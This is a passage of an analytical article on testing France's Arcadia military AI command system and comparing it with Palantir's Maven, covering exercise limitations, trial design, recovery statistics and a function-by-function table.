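The September 2027 exercise would come near the end of that period. If it revealed a serious fault, the developers would have three or four months to fix it before the earliest date the system could enter service. A smaller exercise in the spring would give them much more time.

Officially, the army's other deadlines don't depend on Arcadia. According to Defense News, the army wants a division ready for war in 2027 and a combat-ready corps by 2030. The division will almost certainly have to meet its deadline with older command systems. The corps could have about two years to practise with Arcadia if the schedule holds and the corps is among the first to receive the system.

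At the end of October, Thierry still listed Arcadia among the armed forces' current AI projects, alongside Pendragon, an experimental combat unit of robots, and the partnership with Mistral. Pendragon is also due in 2027, so the two projects may well compete for the ministry's same few engineers.

### What an exercise cannot show

Jamming is the hardest condition to reproduce. *Rapport d'information sur les drones, la lutte anti-drones* (Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc, 2026), a report by three French senators, describes parts of the Ukrainian front where jamming blocks nearly all radio communications and satellite navigation. An army can't do that over western France without disrupting telephones and aircraft. Organisers can test a complete loss of contact by ordering a unit to switch off a link, but a partly working link is often worse for software because some messages arrive late, twice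 or not at all.

The senators put the average time between a new technology and the enemy's countermeasure at six weeks, which leaves time for about 15 such rounds between Desmeulles's briefing and the end of 2027. A radio link that held in Orion 26 might therefore fail against the jammers Arcadia faces in service. A better test would be whether the developers can change the system within six weeks and get the new version to every command post.

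Exercises also rarely reproduce losses properly. The three lieutenants who found the forward post in April didn't destroy it, so its staff could carry on. In a war, a strike on the post could kill the only two people who know how to restart the server. Umpires could partly simulate this by sending those two home without warning and leaving the others to cope.

According to Janes, the French military had used SWORD, the program behind the corps phase, only for brigades and smaller units before Orion 26. Deception is difficult to simulate because the simulation supplies the facts. Simulated units normally have a definite type and position, and their reports fit together, whereas real reports contain blurred pictures, wrong coordinates and wooden decoys mistaken for tanks. The organisers can add such errors, but mostly the kinds they already expect.

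The system's errors are easier to measure in a simulation than in war, because the organisers know where every enemy unit is and can count exactly how many it missed or falsely reported. In Ukraine or Iran, nobody had a complete list to check against.

An exercise is also too short to reveal rare faults. If a fault occurs at random about once every 60 days of continuous use, the chance that it does not appear during a two-week exercise is e^(−14/60), or about 79%. Over six months, that chance falls to about 5%. Some problems take even longer to appear, such as a disk that slowly fills up or an image-recognition model that gets worse as the seasons change. The only practical way to find such problems is to let one headquarters use the system every day, which is a good reason to issue an early version before all the forces get the system.

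Le Gleut and colleagues place the "French project" Arcadia in the same category as Maven and Delta, Ukraine's command system, because all three are meant to connect sensors, weapons and command systems. Arcadia is the only one that has not yet been used in a war. The senators want France to make trials in real conditions easier and more frequent. If Ukraine agreed, the army could also test Arcadia on data recorded at the front, which would expose the software to real confusion and deception, though not to real jamming.

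### How to compare Arcadia with Maven fairly

Justel gave no figures for his claim that Arcadia will be more resilient than Maven. France and NATO could test the claim in a joint trial, since Palantir is willing to connect the systems and NATO already has trained Maven users.

1. Use the same data. The organisers would record a day of reports from an exercise and feed it into both systems at the original speed. They would add duplicates, late messages and some deliberately false sightings.
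2. Set the same task. Each staff might have to find 20 missile launchers, propose how to deal with them and rewrite a river-crossing plan after losing a bridge.
3. Swap the staffs. One team would use Arcadia on the first scenario and Maven on the second, while another team did the reverse. Otherwise, the result might depend on which team was better or which scenario was easier.
4. Include the old tools. A third team would do the same work with the software that it uses now. Arcadia could lose to Maven and still be a large improvement for France.
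5. Break something. At a time that the staff does not know in advance, the organisers would cut the link to the rear, and later switch off a server.

Differences in training could skew the comparison, because NATO staff began learning Maven in August 2025 and some will have two years' experience by September 2027. The organisers could choose people who are new to both systems and give them the same number of hours on each. That would compare the software fairly but understate what experienced users can do, so ideally they should also test an experienced team.

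The umpires would record the time each staff took, the launchers it missed, the false ones it accepted and the errors in its plan. After each breakdown, they would also record how long the staff needed to get back to work and how many minutes of data it had lost (15 in the earlier river-crossing example).

Speed and recovery time have to be considered together. Suppose a staff needs 40 minutes for a task with Arcadia, plus another 10 if the link fails. With Maven it needs only 30 minutes, but a failed link adds three hours. If q is the chance that the link fails during a task, the average times are 40 + 10q and 30 + 180q minutes, so Arcadia is faster on average when q is above 10/170, or about 6%. These numbers are invented, but the argument between Justel and Palantir depends on the real values. A centralised system can be better in a quiet headquarters in Belgium and worse in an armoured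 vehicle under attack.

One dramatic demonstration would not show that the system recovers reliably either. A system that fails to recover in 26% of cases would still pass ten tests in a row about one time in 20. To rule out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence, the organisers would need 59 recoveries in a row. They can't hold 59 corps exercises, but engineers could repeat the breakdown automatically on the same hardware, and the staffs would need to take part in only a few of the tests.

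### Arcadia and Maven, function by function

The table below covers the five functions of the Maven Smart System and three other qualities that France claims for Arcadia. "Shown" means published results or descriptions by outsiders show the function working. "Stated" means an official or supplier says the system has it, and "unknown" means their statements do not make clear whether it does.

| Function | Arcadia | Maven Smart System |
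|---|---|---|
| Data fusion | Stated: shares and retrieves operational data | Shown: 179 sources in one American copy |
| Detection in images | Unknown, though Safran.AI takes part | Shown, with weak results in bad weather in 2024 |
| Targeting workflow | Unknown | Shown in the war with Iran |
| Planning aid | Stated: Berthier helps draft courses of action | Stated: language models answer questions and suggest plans |
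| Use at scale | Unknown: exercises only so far | Shown: over 100,000 American users |
| Work after losing a link or server | Stated | Unknown |
| Exchange with allied systems | Stated: designed to NATO's common standards | Shown: 15 systems connected to NATO's version |
| Openness to other suppliers | Stated | Shown: several European firms' tools connected to NATO's version |

Arcadia has no entry marked "shown". The reason may be secrecy more than quality, since the army could have good results that it prefers not to publish. It has also had far less time than the Americans. Still, Justel said least about detection and targeting, the two functions that made Maven famous. If Arcadia turns out to be mainly a system for sharing data and writing plans, it could be very useful to a corps without doing the same work as Maven.

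The comparison also slightly overstates what NATO's Maven has been shown to do, because the evidence on detection, targeting and mass use comes from the American version. The allies would be wrong to assume that their own copy could strike 1,000 targets in a day.

The table could change considerably after the September 2027 exercise if the army publishes results. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale proposed that the government report to parliament every year, starting in 2027, on trials with the forces, allies' use of French systems and spending on AI for command. It did not specify what the army should measure in the trials. Deputies could ask for the time each task took, the number of errors and the time to recover from a lost server without revealing the command post's location.
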